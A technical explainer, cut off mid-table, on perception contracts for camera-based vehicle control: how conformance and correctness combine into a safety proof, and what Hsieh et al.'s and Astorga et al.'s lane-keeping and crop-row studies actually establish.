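# What published perception contracts for vision-based control systems certify

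## The camera-based control loop and the proof that a contract allows

A vision-based control system uses camera images to steer a vehicle. Such systems keep cars in their lanes, guide farm robots between rows of corn, and line up experimental aircraft with a runway. In the usual design, a neural network reduces each image to a few numbers, such as the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car and the road, and a conventional controller turns those numbers into a steering command. Control engineers have been proving properties of such controllers for decades, but it is harder to prove anything about the network because nobody can describe mathematically which images a road will produce in a camera.

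A perception contract still lets designers prove something about the whole system. For each true state of the vehicle, the contract specifies the set of estimates that the perception software may return. Designers choose each set so that the controller keeps the vehicle safe on every estimate in it. They can then prove, as a short theorem, that the vehicle stays safe if the estimates always stay inside these sets. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has applied the idea since 2022 to lane keeping, crop-row following, aircraft landing and drone racing.

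Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, a January 2024 article for general readers, credits the group with proving the safety of lane tracking in cars and of landing systems in aircraft. It later explains the condition by comparing it to a driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, and who can therefore avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. The comparison is a good one, because staying 5 below is safe if the 5 mph error bound is correct, but doing so doesn't test whether the bound is correct.

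### From the road to the steering wheel

The standard example is a small electric car, the Polaris GEM e2. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies it in a detailed simulation. The car's state x is its position and heading. The camera image depends on both x and the environment parameters w, which are the light, the road surface and the type of lane marking.

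State and environment parameters together produce an image. LaneNet, a widely used neural network for lane detection, takes the image at 512 by 256 pixels and identifies the pixels that belong to lane markings. Further code fits curves to those pixels, warps them into a bird's-eye view and computes the distance d from the lane centre and the heading difference ψ between car and lane. The percept is the set of numbers that the controller uses, here d and ψ. Their true values are the ground truth, which a simulator supplies exactly and a real car can get from a more accurate sensor. The observer, o(x, w), is the whole chain from true state to estimate, including the scene, camera, network and post-processing.

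The controller g then acts on the estimate. This car has the Stanley controller, a standard steering rule that sets the wheels to the angle ψ + arctan(0.45·d / speed), up to a limit of 0.61 radians (35 degrees). The car moves according to its dynamics f, the camera takes the next image from the new position, and the loop closes:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( o( x(t), w ) ) )

Suppose the car is 1.2 m off the centre, points straight along the lane and drives at 2.8 m/s. With a perfect estimate, the rule gives a steering angle of about 11 degrees, and a tenth of a second later the car is 5 cm nearer the centre. If the observer returns 0.4 m instead, the angle is under 4 degrees and the car moves not quite 2 cm nearer. If it returns 0.4 m on the *other* side of the centre line, the car steers by the same small angle the wrong way and moves 2 cm further out. The controller works as designed in all three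 cases. After an error, the camera takes the next image from a slightly worse position, so the network's errors affect which images it receives next. This is one reason why accuracy on a fixed set of test pictures is not enough to determine whether the car stays in its lane.

### A lane has no definition in pixels

A proof that LaneNet finds the lane correctly would have to show, for example, that the output is 1.2 m left for every image of a road taken from 1.2 m left of the centre. A colour image of this size is a list of 393,216 numbers, and no formula determines which lists are images of a road taken from that position. It is also unclear whether the set should include images of the road in rain, with a shadow across the marking, or with patched asphalt. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, accept that engineers can therefore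 test this part of the system extensively but cannot formally prove it correct.

Researchers also prove other properties of networks, such as local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image barely change the output. This helps against an attacker who tampers with pixels, but it doesn't show that the output is correct for the actual road. A network that returned zero for every image would be perfectly robust, but a car relying on it would leave the road at the first bend.

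The lane is 4 m wide, so the car's true distance from the centre must never exceed 2 m. This requirement depends only on the car's state, which equations can describe, and not on the camera's pixels. Contracts therefore judge an estimate by its effect on the car. In the formulation of Astorga and colleagues, an estimate is acceptable, regardless of how far it is from the truth, if the controller acting on it keeps the system inside the set of states that the safety proof relies on.

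### Conformance, correctness and the induction that joins them

A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the contract relative to a set of starting states, a larger region of states, a range of environment parameters and a requirement R, the set of states where the vehicle is supposed to remain. M has to meet two conditions.

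- Conformance: for every state x in the region and every w in the range, the estimate o(x, w) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: take the real observer out of the loop and put M in its place, so that in state x the controller may receive any member of M(x). Every run of this substitute system from the starting states remains in R.

Correctness involves only the dynamics, the controller and M, all of which engineers can write down, so established methods apply. One method looks for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the proof is complete. Another method computes the reachable set, meaning all states the system can get to from its starting states. Tools usually compute an over-estimate of this set, and if the over-estimate stays within R, so does the system.

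A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy and correctness harder. If M(x) contains every conceivable estimate, any observer conforms, but no controller can keep a car on the road when it may receive any of them. With only the ground truth in M(x), correctness is the ordinary textbook problem, but no camera-based observer conforms. A useful contract has to lie between these extremes, and nothing guarantees that one exists.

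When it does, the real system satisfies R by Proposition 1 of Li and colleagues, provided that the region contains every state the real system can reach. The proof is by induction over time steps. The real vehicle starts in a state where the substitute system may also start. If at some step the vehicle is in a state x that the substitute could also have reached, then by conformance the real estimate is a member of M(x). The substitute can pick the same estimate, and because it has the same controller and dynamics, it can move to the same next state. Every state the vehicle reaches is therefore one the substitute could have reached. None of those states lies outside R, so the vehicle never leaves R.

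The argument does not use probability. It holds even if the errors are correlated, all point the same way, or are the worst permitted at every step. The weather may also change from one image to the next, as long as it stays within the range for which M conforms. Few guarantees about machine learning are this strong, and this one's strength comes from the word "every" in the definition of conformance.

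Theorem 3.1 of Astorga and colleagues reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different proof. They start with a model of the vehicle and its surroundings in which perception is perfect, and an invariant that proves this idealised system safe. Their contract is a logical formula over pairs of ground truth and estimate, and it admits a pair only if acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. The induction tracks a real state alongside a matching model state. The contract ensures that each controller step preserves the invariant, and the model matches each step the vehicle takes. The invariant therefore holds for the real system too.

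*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) has the most compact version of the proof. It starts from an invariant R inside the safe states and requires both conditions only for states x in R: the estimate lies in M(x), and every estimate in M(x) leads to a next state in R. A vehicle that starts in R is therefore still in R after one step and, by induction, after every later step.

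### What the theorem takes for granted

The safety proof depends chiefly on the premise that perception conforms to the contract at every state the vehicle reaches. Hsieh and colleagues, who call their version of a contract an "approximate abstraction of perception", prove the counterpart of Proposition 1 for an M that covers the observer in all states and all environments, but they add that they cannot guarantee this coverage for the M they construct. They describe their safety proof as holding "under a strong assumption". Miao and colleagues write that earlier work validated conformance empirically, from input and output data. Astorga and colleagues write that a contract learned from images does not show that the system is safe in its real environment, because they have sampled only some states and nobody can formalise the environment.

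The equations also have to cover the real vehicle. Astorga and colleagues define this requirement with a simulation relation, which pairs real states with model states. Paired states must have the same ground truth, and every real starting state must be paired with one of the model's starting states. Whatever the real vehicle does in response to a steering command, the model must have a possible move that ends in a state paired with the new real state. The model may be much simpler than reality. For instance, a model that allows skidding up to some limit need not represent how wet the road is.

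The equations in Hsieh and colleagues' lane study, however, do not allow for skidding. At a fixed speed, each steering angle leads to exactly one next position. They also run a version in which the speed may lie anywhere between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s. No real car fits a model with a single outcome, because it would have to reach the predicted point exactly. Letting the model return a small set of next states would fix this, and Hsieh and colleagues remark that this generalisation would not much affect their framework or results. It would change the numbers, though, because allowing for more deviation from tyres and wind leaves less room for camera error, as the example below will show.

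Writing the estimate as o(x, w) also implicitly assumes that it depends only on the present state and environment. An observer that combines several frames, or filters its estimates over time, has memory, so two runs that pass through the same state can yield different estimates. The theorem still holds if one counts the memory as part of the state or makes M(x) wide enough for every history, but either choice leaves more to check. Astorga and colleagues list contracts over sequences of frames as future work.

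The controller must also be safe when it receives the true values. Miao and colleagues explicitly assume that an ideal observer and controller exist that keep the vehicle in R. This requirement is the least controversial one here, since control engineers routinely design for it, and a contract's designer also gets the invariant from it.

Proposition 1 requires a region that contains the reachable states of the real system, which are what the analysis is meant to find. Li and colleagues concede that this "may seem circular", but answer that the region can be a very crude over-estimate and that the contract then proves a much sharper bound. For example, a car that starts within 1.2 m of the centre and drives at 2.8 m/s for one second cannot end up more than 4 m from the centre, whatever its network returns. One can establish conformance over that strip and then use the contract to show that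 the car in fact stays within, say, 1.3 m. The argument is not circular because the first bound does not depend on the camera.

Such bounds become useless for long runs, because a car can travel too far in an hour. An alternative is to compute the reachable set of the *substitute* system, which needs only M and the equations, and check whether it lies inside the region where M conforms. If it does, the premise follows by induction. The vehicle starts in the region, so its first estimate conforms, so its next state belongs to the computed set, which lies in the region, so its next estimate conforms, and so on. This proof doesn't assume anything about where the vehicle will be later. Miao and colleagues use this method, with R as both the region and the requirement. The drawback is that the observer must conform on all of R, including states the vehicle might never reach, such as being at the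 edge of the lane with the camera facing away from the road.

### A car in one dimension

All of this fits into a toy example. Forget the heading and let the state be the offset d from the lane centre, in metres. The observer returns d + e, where e is the estimation error. At each step the controller moves the car back by half of the estimated offset, so the new offset is

d′ = d − 0.5·(d + e) = 0.5d − 0.5e

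With perfect perception the offset halves at every step. How large may e be?

That depends on what one wants to prove. Suppose the car must stay within 1.2 m of the centre if it starts within 1.2 m. The new offset is at most 0.5·1.2 + 0.5·|e|, which is no more than 1.2 if |e| ≤ 1.2. So the interval from −1.2 to 1.2 is invariant under any sequence of errors up to 1.2 m. The contract "the estimate is within 1.2 m of the truth" is correct, and if the observer conforms to it on that interval, the proof is finished. An error of 1.2 m is enormous for a lane camera, but the contract can allow it because, with feedback, only half the old offset and half the error carry over into the new offset.

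A contract that varies with the state can allow still larger errors. At offset d, the car remains within 1.2 m exactly when e lies between d − 2.4 and d + 2.4. In the centre, that allows an error of 2.4 m either way. At d = 1.2, it allows errors from −1.2 to +3.6. The observer may place the car much too far out, because the car then only steers inwards too hard, but it may not place the car on the wrong side of the centre line. The full set of tolerable errors is easy to describe for this toy example. For the real car, with its trigonometric steering rule and steering limit, Astorga and colleagues warn that a reasonable logic may be unable to express the full set, so they search for simpler sets inside it.

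Disturbances reduce the tolerable error. In the same toy example, if wind can push the car by up to 10 cm per step, the worst new offset from d = 1.2 is 0.6 + 0.5·|e| + 0.1, so the tolerable error drops from 1.2 m to 1.0 m.

A stricter requirement is that the car never moves further from the centre. Control engineers like this kind of requirement because it leads towards stability. They take a Lyapunov function, which is a non-negative measure of distance from the goal, and show that it decreases steadily. Here |d| can serve as that function. Even a Lyapunov function that only never increases gives invariants, because its value can never exceed its starting value. But the condition |0.5d − 0.5e| ≤ |d| holds for all errors of size up to |d| and fails for some larger ones, so the tolerance shrinks as the car approaches the centre. The observer may err by up to 60 cm when the car is 60 cm from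 the centre, by up to 1 cm when it is 1 cm away, and not at all when it is at the centre, which is a requirement no camera meets.

The requirement is too strict, since a car that wobbles around the middle of its lane is in no danger. Hsieh and colleagues found that their contracts for the lane car failed around the centre of the lane, so they tried a fixed barrier, which lets the tracking error rise and fall as long as it stays below a constant. Astorga and colleagues chose a compromise, a relaxed invariant in which the Lyapunov function may increase only if its new value is at most a threshold ρ. In the toy example, this means |d′| ≤ max(|d|, ρ). The table gives the largest error, in either direction, that each requirement allows, with ρ set to 0.3 m for illustration.

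| True offset d | Stay within 1.2 m | Never move further out | Relaxed, ρ = 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.4 m | 0 m | 0.6 m |
| 0.1 m | 2.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.3 m | 2.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| 0.6 m | 1.8 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |

The middle columns show opposite trends. Staying in the lane allows the largest perception errors at the centre, whereas never drifting outwards requires the smallest errors there. A statement such as "the network meets its contract in 95% of cases" therefore means little without knowing which requirement the contract came from, since the same network can do very well under one requirement and very badly under another on the same images.

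Contracts for stability include the relaxation in their definition. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the same definition of conformance but change correctness. A given function V must now be a Lyapunov function for the substitute system with respect to a target *set* of states. V must decrease for every estimate that M permits, and strictly so outside the target. The proof then guarantees that the system converges to the target set, but not to any smaller set within it. For their landing aircraft, the target is the region around the reference path where V is at most 6.48, which corresponds to a position error of up to 3.6 m when the aircraft's orientation is exactly right.

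With more than one dimension, a distance measure that never increases may not be enough to keep the car in the region where the training images were collected. Hsieh and colleagues and Astorga and colleagues both measure the lane car's distance from its goal as √(d² + ψ²), where d is the offset from the centre in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. Both collect training images with the car at most 1.2 m from the centre and at most 15 degrees out of line. In the worst corner of that box, the measure is about 1.23. If it never increases, the offset never exceeds 1.23 m, which is well inside the 2 m limit. But a measure of 1.23 also allows a heading error of 1.23 radians, or 70 degrees, if the offset is small. The steering rule may well prevent this, but a proof that the car stays where the images were collected needs an additional argument about the heading.

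Finally, suppose a single estimate breaks the contract. The car is at d = 1.2 m, the edge of the invariant, and the error is −1.4 m, beyond the −1.2 m that the contract permits. The estimate is then −0.2 m, which puts the car 20 cm on the wrong side of the centre line. The controller therefore moves the car 10 cm farther from the centre line, to 1.3 m, which is outside the invariant.

The car is still 70 cm from the edge of the lane, but it is now in a state that the invariant excludes, and nobody has assumed or checked anything about the observer there. If the old error bound of 1.2 m also holds at an offset of 1.3 m, the offset will be at most 1.25 m at the next step and 1.225 m after that, moving back towards the invariant. If the error at 1.3 m is −2.8 m, the next offset is 2.05 m and the car is out of its lane. The theorem does not determine which of these will happen. Had the same error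 of −1.4 m occurred at an offset of 0.5 m, the car would have moved to 0.95 m and the invariant would have held, so the effect of violations depends on where they happen as well as how often. The induction requires every estimate in the run to conform, which means 6,000 in a row for a ten-minute drive at ten estimates a second, but the papers measure conformance as a share of samples.

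## Lane keeping with an error tolerance computed from the controller

In their 2022 study of the GEM car, Hsieh and colleagues sized the sets in the perception contract by calculating how wrong an estimate may be before the controller makes a bad move, rather than by measuring the network's usual errors and making the sets big enough to cover most of them. Their sets are never too large for the safety proof, but they may be too small for LaneNet, and in experiments they measured how often LaneNet's estimates fall outside the sets.

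The car in this study is a model in Gazebo, a robot simulator that also renders the camera images. It drives at a constant 2.8 m/s on a straight road. LaneNet consists of two 18-layer networks, one that picks out the pixels of lane markings and one that sorts those pixels into separate lines. For the motion, the study uses the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that neither slips. If y is the offset from the lane centre in metres, θ the heading relative to the lane and δ the steering angle, one step of a tenth of a second gives

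y′ = y + 0.28·sin(θ + δ)

θ′ = θ + 0.16·sin(δ)

The car covers 0.28 m per step, and 0.16 is that distance divided by the wheelbase of 1.75 m. The angle δ comes from the Stanley rule.

### A centre from the images, a radius from the steering rule

Hsieh and colleagues divide the car's states into a rectangular grid. The grid covers offsets up to 1.2 m either side of the lane centre and headings up to 15 degrees either side of straight ahead, and the starting states have the same limits. The offset is divided into 8 intervals of 0.3 m and the heading into 5, 10 or 20 intervals, giving 40, 80 or 160 cells. Each cell has its own rule for which estimates the contract allows.

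LaneNet's errors have a bias that differs from cell to cell. The allowed set for each cell is therefore centred on A·z\* + b, a linear regression fit of the network's average estimate on labelled images as a function of the ground truth z\*. A is a 2 by 2 matrix and b is a pair of numbers, so the images affect the contract only through these six numbers per cell, and the spread of the estimates around their average does not affect it.

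The allowed set is a disc around this centre, and its radius comes from an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖z − (A·z\* + b)‖ over all states x in the cell and all estimates z, subject to the condition that the controller, acting on z in state x, breaks the requirement.

The main experiment requires that √(d² + ψ²), the distance measure from the previous section, not increase from one step to the next. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, searches for the bad estimate nearest to the centre. The distance it finds may exceed the true minimum by up to a margin that Gurobi also computes, so the radius is that distance minus the margin. If no bad estimate exists, the radius is infinite. The whole calculation takes 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

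By construction, every estimate inside the disc is closer to the centre than the nearest estimate that would break the requirement, so no allowed estimate can break the requirement. This would also be true for a much worse network, but its estimates would fall outside their discs more often.

The study's constants are enough to calculate a radius by hand. Suppose a car is 1.2 m off the centre and points straight along the lane, and the regression centre coincides with the truth. In this state the distance measure grows as soon as the wheels turn outwards, and the correct estimate turns them 11 degrees inwards. If LaneNet's offset estimate is correct, its heading estimate can be off by up to 11 degrees, or 0.19 radians, before the wheels turn outwards. If the heading estimate is correct, the offset estimate can be off by up to 1.2 m. The nearest bad estimate is almost purely a heading error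 and lies about 0.19 from the truth, so that is the largest possible radius. Because the formula weights a metre and a radian equally, the same disc limits the offset error to 19 cm, less than a sixth of the 1.2 m that the controller tolerates.

An estimate outside the disc is therefore not necessarily dangerous. If LaneNet placed this car 50 cm too close to the centre, the estimate would violate the contract, but the car would still steer in the correct direction. A year later, Astorga and colleagues used the same two vehicles but had an algorithm learn sets of other shapes.

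The bias correction moves the disc towards LaneNet's average estimate, which helps the disc cover LaneNet's outputs. But if the bias points towards the bad estimates, the disc has to shrink. In the extreme case, the average estimate is itself bad and the allowed set is empty.

### What the check of the C code adds

Gurobi works with formulas, but a car runs code, so Hsieh and colleagues repeat the correctness proof with CBMC, a tool that checks a C program for all possible inputs. They write the contract as a C function that accepts any state in the grid and returns an arbitrary estimate from the disc for that state. They connect this function to C code for the Stanley rule and the bicycle model, and CBMC confirms the requirement for all the contracts they computed.

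The CBMC check closes a small gap between the steering formula and the code that implements it. The formula contains arctan(0.45·d / speed), which a programmer would normally write with the library function atan2, because it takes the numerator and denominator separately and so avoids a division by zero. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, a preprint of the same study, point out that it is unclear whether a proof about the formula still holds for such code. The check also guards against a mistake in the solver's answer. It provides no evidence about LaneNet's conformance, because the program that CBMC examines does not include LaneNet.

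### How often LaneNet met the contract

The paper measures conformance by drawing states uniformly from each cell, rendering an image for each state and computing the share of estimates that fall inside the disc. It calls this share "precision". Each cell has at least 300 images, which show roads with two, four or six lanes, by day or at dawn.

| Cells | Size of one cell | Images, at 300 per cell | Computing time for the contract |
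|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 m by 6° | 12,000 | 271 s |
| 80 | 0.3 m by 3° | 24,000 | 617 s |
| 160 | 0.3 m by 1.5° | 48,000 | 1,097 s |

The results are heat maps in which darker green means a higher share. With 160 cells, several cells exceed 90%. The coarser grids, which differ only in having wider heading strips, have lower shares for two reasons. A straight-line fit follows LaneNet's average less closely over a large cell than over a small one. The radius also has to be small enough for the worst state in the cell, so a smaller cell that leaves out that state can have a larger disc. Hsieh and colleagues expect still finer grids to give higher shares.

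The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the percept, which would soon become a problem for systems more complex than lane keeping. The paper therefore also tests a division into four quadrants and eight rings of increasing tracking error, and the resulting maps show the same weak areas.

Conformance also rises when the test images show only the two-lane road, because LaneNet's estimates then vary less and more of them fit in a disc of the same size. Conformance therefore depends on the mixture of roads as well as on the network. A contract could meet its target on two-lane roads but miss it on a mixture of all three road types, even with the same car.

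### The hole in the middle of the lane

All the maps have a white patch around the point where the car is centered in the lane and points straight ahead. The share of conforming estimates there is near zero because, as in the toy example, a requirement never to move further from the goal allows no error at the goal itself.

For the GEM car, the error tolerance shrinks quickly near the lane centre. At 10 cm from the centre, with the car pointing straight ahead, the largest possible radius is about 0.016, which corresponds to 1.6 cm of offset or 0.9 degrees of heading. At the exact centre it is zero. Since the radius has to suit the worst state in a cell, every cell that touches the centre has a radius of zero, in any grid. Finer cells shrink this zero-radius region but can't eliminate it. LaneNet's bias adds to the problem. Near the centre, even a slight bias makes the average estimate unacceptable,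 and the allowed set is then empty.

There is good evidence that the requirement, not LaneNet, causes the hole. The paper repeats the calculation with the same network and other measures of tracking error, and in each case the hole lies where the chosen measure is zero. With the offset alone, the hole becomes a white band along the middle of the lane, for all headings. With |ψ + arctan(0.45·d / speed)|, the size of the steering angle before the limit applies, the band runs diagonally through the map, along the states in which the car already points back towards the centre at the angle the rule prescribes.

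Hsieh and colleagues argue that the hole doesn't matter because a car in the middle of its lane is safe. This is reasonable as a claim about the car but less satisfactory for the proof. The induction from the previous section needs a conforming estimate at every step, so it stops applying when a working controller steers the car into the hole. A separate argument has to cover the time the car spends near the centre.

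### The barrier and the corners

The remedy was to use the fixed barrier from the previous section, with the limit on √(d² + ψ²) set at 1.27. Hsieh explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2023), that the starting states go up to 1.23 and the edge of the lane begins at 2, so any barrier from 1.23 to just below 2 separates the two. With the limit at 1.27, the white patch in the middle of the maps disappears, though these maps cover only the two-lane road.

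Little of the improvement comes from LaneNet. A car at the exact centre moves only 16 cm sideways in one step even at full lock, so no estimate can take it past the barrier. The same is true of most of the grid. A car that is 0.9 m off the centre, points 15 degrees outwards and steers outwards as hard as it can reaches a value of 1.17. Computing the radius separately for each cell therefore gives an infinite radius in six of the eight offset strips, where every estimate conforms.

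In this example, however, the next state is 1.11 m off the centre with a heading of 20 degrees, which is outside the grid. No images were rendered there, so the heat map contains no evidence about the step from that state.

At large headings, a car can slightly cross the barrier even with perfect perception. For example, a car about 0.78 m off the centre and pointing 1 radian (57 degrees) outwards is practically on the barrier. Its wheels are already at their limit, but its value still rises by about 0.001 at the next step. Strictly speaking, the set with value 1.27 or less is therefore not an invariant, although the car is in no danger of leaving the lane and a better set would be easy to choose.

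Two corners of the map stay white under both requirements. In these states the car is near the edge of the grid and points outwards. Hsieh and colleagues call them the truly unsafe states, and the dissertation adds that they lie close to the barrier, so the car can leave the set from there. But the car would recover if its position and heading were estimated correctly. In the extreme corner, where the car is 1.2 m off and points 15 degrees outwards, the controller responds to a correct estimate by turning the wheels 26 degrees inwards, and the value falls from 1.23 to 1.16. Turning them about 6 degrees inwards would be enough to keep it below 1.27. If LaneNet had no bias there, the disc at this point could have a radius of about 0.35, which is 35 cm or 20 degrees. Almost no estimates conform, which suggests that LaneNet's estimates are badly biased or widely scattered when the car is about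 to leave its lane. The heat maps are useful for finding these states, where a correct estimate matters most.

### Fifty short drives

Hsieh and colleagues also run the car using the 40-cell contract, the least precise version, by feeding the controller a random estimate from the allowed set at each step. For comparison, they run the car from the same starting points with LaneNet and with the true values. Each of the 50 runs lasts 3 seconds and covers about 8 m of road. The car starts between 0.6 and 0.9 m off the centre with a heading error of at most 3 degrees.

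The average tracking error with the contract stays close to that with LaneNet, and both differ from the error with perfect perception. The authors take this as evidence that the substitute system closely approximates the real one on average. The result somewhat supports the regression, since a disc around LaneNet's average estimate should produce LaneNet's average behaviour.

This is weak support for safety. The contract is supposed to cover the worst permitted estimates, but a random draw mostly yields moderate ones, and agreement between averages does not rule out rare large errors. The starting points also avoid the white corners. A correctly steered car that starts 0.6 m off the centre ends a run about 15 cm from it, in a cell where the allowed set is a single point or empty. The paper does not report which estimate the controller received there.

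### The robot between the crop rows

The second system is a small farm robot that drives under the leaves between two rows of plants, using a navigation system named CropFollow. Its network, a general-purpose 18-layer image network called ResNet-18, estimates the robot's offset from the line midway between the rows and its heading error relative to that line. A modified Stanley rule sets the rate of turn instead of a steering angle. The robot moves at 1 m/s between rows 0.76 m apart, so it hits the plants when its offset exceeds 0.38 m. Hsieh and colleagues also want to keep the heading error below 30 degrees, because beyond that the network becomes very inaccurate and the robot may not recover.

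The grid covers offsets up to 0.228 m and headings up to 30 degrees, with 25, 100 or 400 cells. The simulated images come from five plant fields, three with corn at different growth stages and two with tobacco. The maps closely resemble the car's. Finer grids give higher shares, the corners where the robot points outwards stay white, and a white band runs diagonally through the middle, as it did for the car with the same measure of tracking error.

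This confirms that the method works with another network, another vehicle and very different scenery, and that the hole appears wherever this requirement is used. It is weaker evidence that the robot stays off the plants. The requirement here is that |ψ + arctan(0.1·d / speed)| does not increase. If the robot is 0.2 m off the centre and points 0.1 radians outwards, this measure is 0.12. If the robot then drifts out to 0.38 m while its heading falls to 0.082 radians, the measure is still 0.12, but the robot has reached the plants. Proving that the measure never increases therefore doesn't by itself show that the robot stays in its row, a problem the car's main requirement doesn't have.

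The 2022 paper also mistakenly defines a state as unsafe only if both the offset and the heading error are large, so a robot driving straight along the top of the plants would count as safe. Hsieh corrects this in the dissertation by requiring the robot to stay within both limits.

### A conformance rate is not a probability of safety

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of conforming estimates in the maps as the probability that the whole system is safe. That conclusion requires knowing how the sampling distribution relates to the states and environments the car will actually encounter.

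The paper samples states uniformly, so a cell near the edge of the grid counts as much toward the average conformance rate as one in the middle. A real car with a working controller spends most of its time near the middle, where the paper's maps show conformance near zero under the requirement that the tracking error never increase. Its conformance rate on the road could therefore be far below the grid average. Under the barrier requirement, the rate for the same drive with the same estimates would be close to 100%.

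The introduction to the 2022 paper puts the result more strongly than the warning does. It states that the system is safe in parts of the state space where conformance exceeds 90%, because the contract there is "likely to be an exact abstraction" of the perception system. An exact abstraction has to contain every estimate, so if 30 of 300 test images in a cell produce estimates outside the disc, the contract cannot be an exact abstraction in that cell. At ten images a second, 90% conformance would mean an average of one violation per second if the car met images in the same proportions as the test did.

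Measuring the rate on the road would partly answer the question, but it requires knowing the car's true state at every moment. Hsieh suggests using a second source of position, such as GPS, as a noisy substitute for the ground truth while the car drives. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution and adds a separate offline step to validate the guarantee in the setting where the system will operate.

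## Lane keeping with contracts learned as logical formulas

The discs of the 2022 study are quick to compute, but they exclude many harmless estimates. Astorga and colleagues therefore use a program, Perceptor, to determine the shape of each allowed set. Perceptor searches for a logical formula that accepts every harmless estimate the network produced on a collection of labelled images. The formula must also reject every estimate, observed or not, that would lead the controller to break the requirement.

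The car, LaneNet and the Stanley controller are the same as in 2022, but the time step is 0.05 seconds instead of 0.1. The requirement is the relaxed invariant, under which V = √(d² + ψ²) may grow only up to a threshold ρ. Astorga and colleagues try ρ = 0 (the strict requirement) and ρ = 1.0.

### A learner and a solver take turns

The training images come from the Gazebo simulator and cover the same roads, lighting and range of states as in 2022. Running LaneNet on them gives 24,144 pairs, each with a true value and an estimate. The solver Gurobi labels a pair good if the controller, acting on the estimate, meets the requirement, and bad if it doesn't. In some experiments the speed can be anywhere between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, and a pair is then good only if the requirement holds at every speed in that range.

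Astorga and colleagues divide the states into 40 regions, and Perceptor looks for a separate contract in each one:

1. A decision-tree learner builds a tree of yes-or-no questions that separates the good pairs from the bad ones. Ordinary learners of this kind tolerate a few misplaced examples, but this one keeps adding questions until none remain. The finished tree is a logical formula.
2. Gurobi searches for a pair that the formula accepts but on which the controller would break the requirement. It searches all possible pairs in the region, not only those from the images.
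3. If Gurobi finds such a pair, Perceptor adds it to the data as a bad example and the learner starts again. If no such pair exists, the formula is a contract.

For the car, the loop took an average of 6 to 31 rounds per region, depending on the experiment, and 141 rounds for the slowest region. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, because Gurobi selects from infinitely many pairs.

The questions compare sums and differences of a few quantities with constants. The two-feature version uses the errors in offset and heading, so within a region its formula must treat an error the same way in every state. If an error is harmless at an offset of 0.7 m and harmful at 1.1 m, and the images contain the harmless case, no two-feature contract exists for a region that covers both offsets. The four-feature version uses the true offset, the true heading and both estimates, so its formula can allow an error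 in one state and forbid it in another.

### How much a threshold of 1.0 demands

The threshold ρ is 1.0, which is not small given that V is at most 1.23 among the starting states. About 82% of the starting states, by area, lie below ρ, and in those states V may grow as long as it does not pass 1.0. Astorga and colleagues nevertheless describe ρ as a small threshold, below which the car is already close to the centre and well aligned.

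In most of them, no estimate can push it past 1.0. At 2.8 m/s the car covers 14 cm per step. Even if it points 15 degrees outwards and steers outwards as hard as it can, it moves less than 11 cm sideways and turns by less than 3 degrees. A car within 0.84 m of the centre, with a heading inside the sampled range, therefore meets the relaxed requirement at the next step whatever its network returns.

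Astorga and colleagues describe one region that measures 0.6 m by about 3 degrees. Forty regions of that size fill the sampled range exactly, in four strips arranged by offset from the centre. The two inner strips, which contain half of the regions, reach only 0.6 m from the centre. The requirement therefore does not constrain LaneNet's output in those 20 regions, and a network that returned random numbers would meet it there.

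With V never above 1.23, the car still stays in its lane, but meeting the relaxed requirement does not show that it approaches the centre. A car that weaves between one metre left and one metre right of the centre would meet the requirement.

### One learned formula

For a car between 0.6 and 1.2 m to the left of the centre line, pointing 0.10 to 0.16 radians (roughly 6 to 9 degrees) back towards it, Perceptor learned this contract:

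if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163,

then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415,

else θ + ψ < 0.132

Here y and θ are the true offset and heading, and d and ψ are LaneNet's estimates of them. The estimates have the opposite sign, so perfect perception gives d = −y and ψ = −θ, and the offset and heading errors are y + d and θ + ψ. The offset error is positive when the estimate places the car too far to the right, which here means too close to the centre or beyond it. The heading error is positive when the estimated heading points more sharply inwards than the true one. A positive error in either estimate makes the controller steer less firmly towards the centre.

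When the car is 0.9 m from the centre and points 0.13 radians inwards, the contract allows LaneNet to place it up to 16 cm too close to the centre if it gets the heading right. If LaneNet gets the offset right, it may misjudge the heading by up to 0.13 radians, or 7.6 degrees. The contract does not limit how far out LaneNet may place the car. A disc could not express this one-sided tolerance.

Under the middle line of the formula, a car more than about 1.12 m out, with the same heading correctly estimated, may appear up to 41 cm too close to the centre, whereas the limit at 0.7 m is 16 cm. The car's motion does not explain this difference. The formula admits errors that would break the strict requirement, so it must belong to the relaxed one, and at 0.7 m no estimate can break the relaxed requirement. The learner only had to accept the good pairs it received and reject the bad ones, so the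 boundary could fall anywhere between them. An estimate that violates a learned contract may therefore be harmless, as with the discs.

### How many contracts Perceptor found

Astorga and colleagues call a region safe if all its training pairs are good, and unsafe if at least one is bad. The table shows the number of safe and unsafe regions in which Perceptor found a contract for the car.

| Threshold and speed | Features | Safe regions | Unsafe regions | Average time per safe region |
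|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0, 2.8 m/s | two | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 577 s |
| ρ = 0, 2.8 m/s | four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 1,035 s |
| ρ = 1.0, 2.8 m/s | two | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 72 s |
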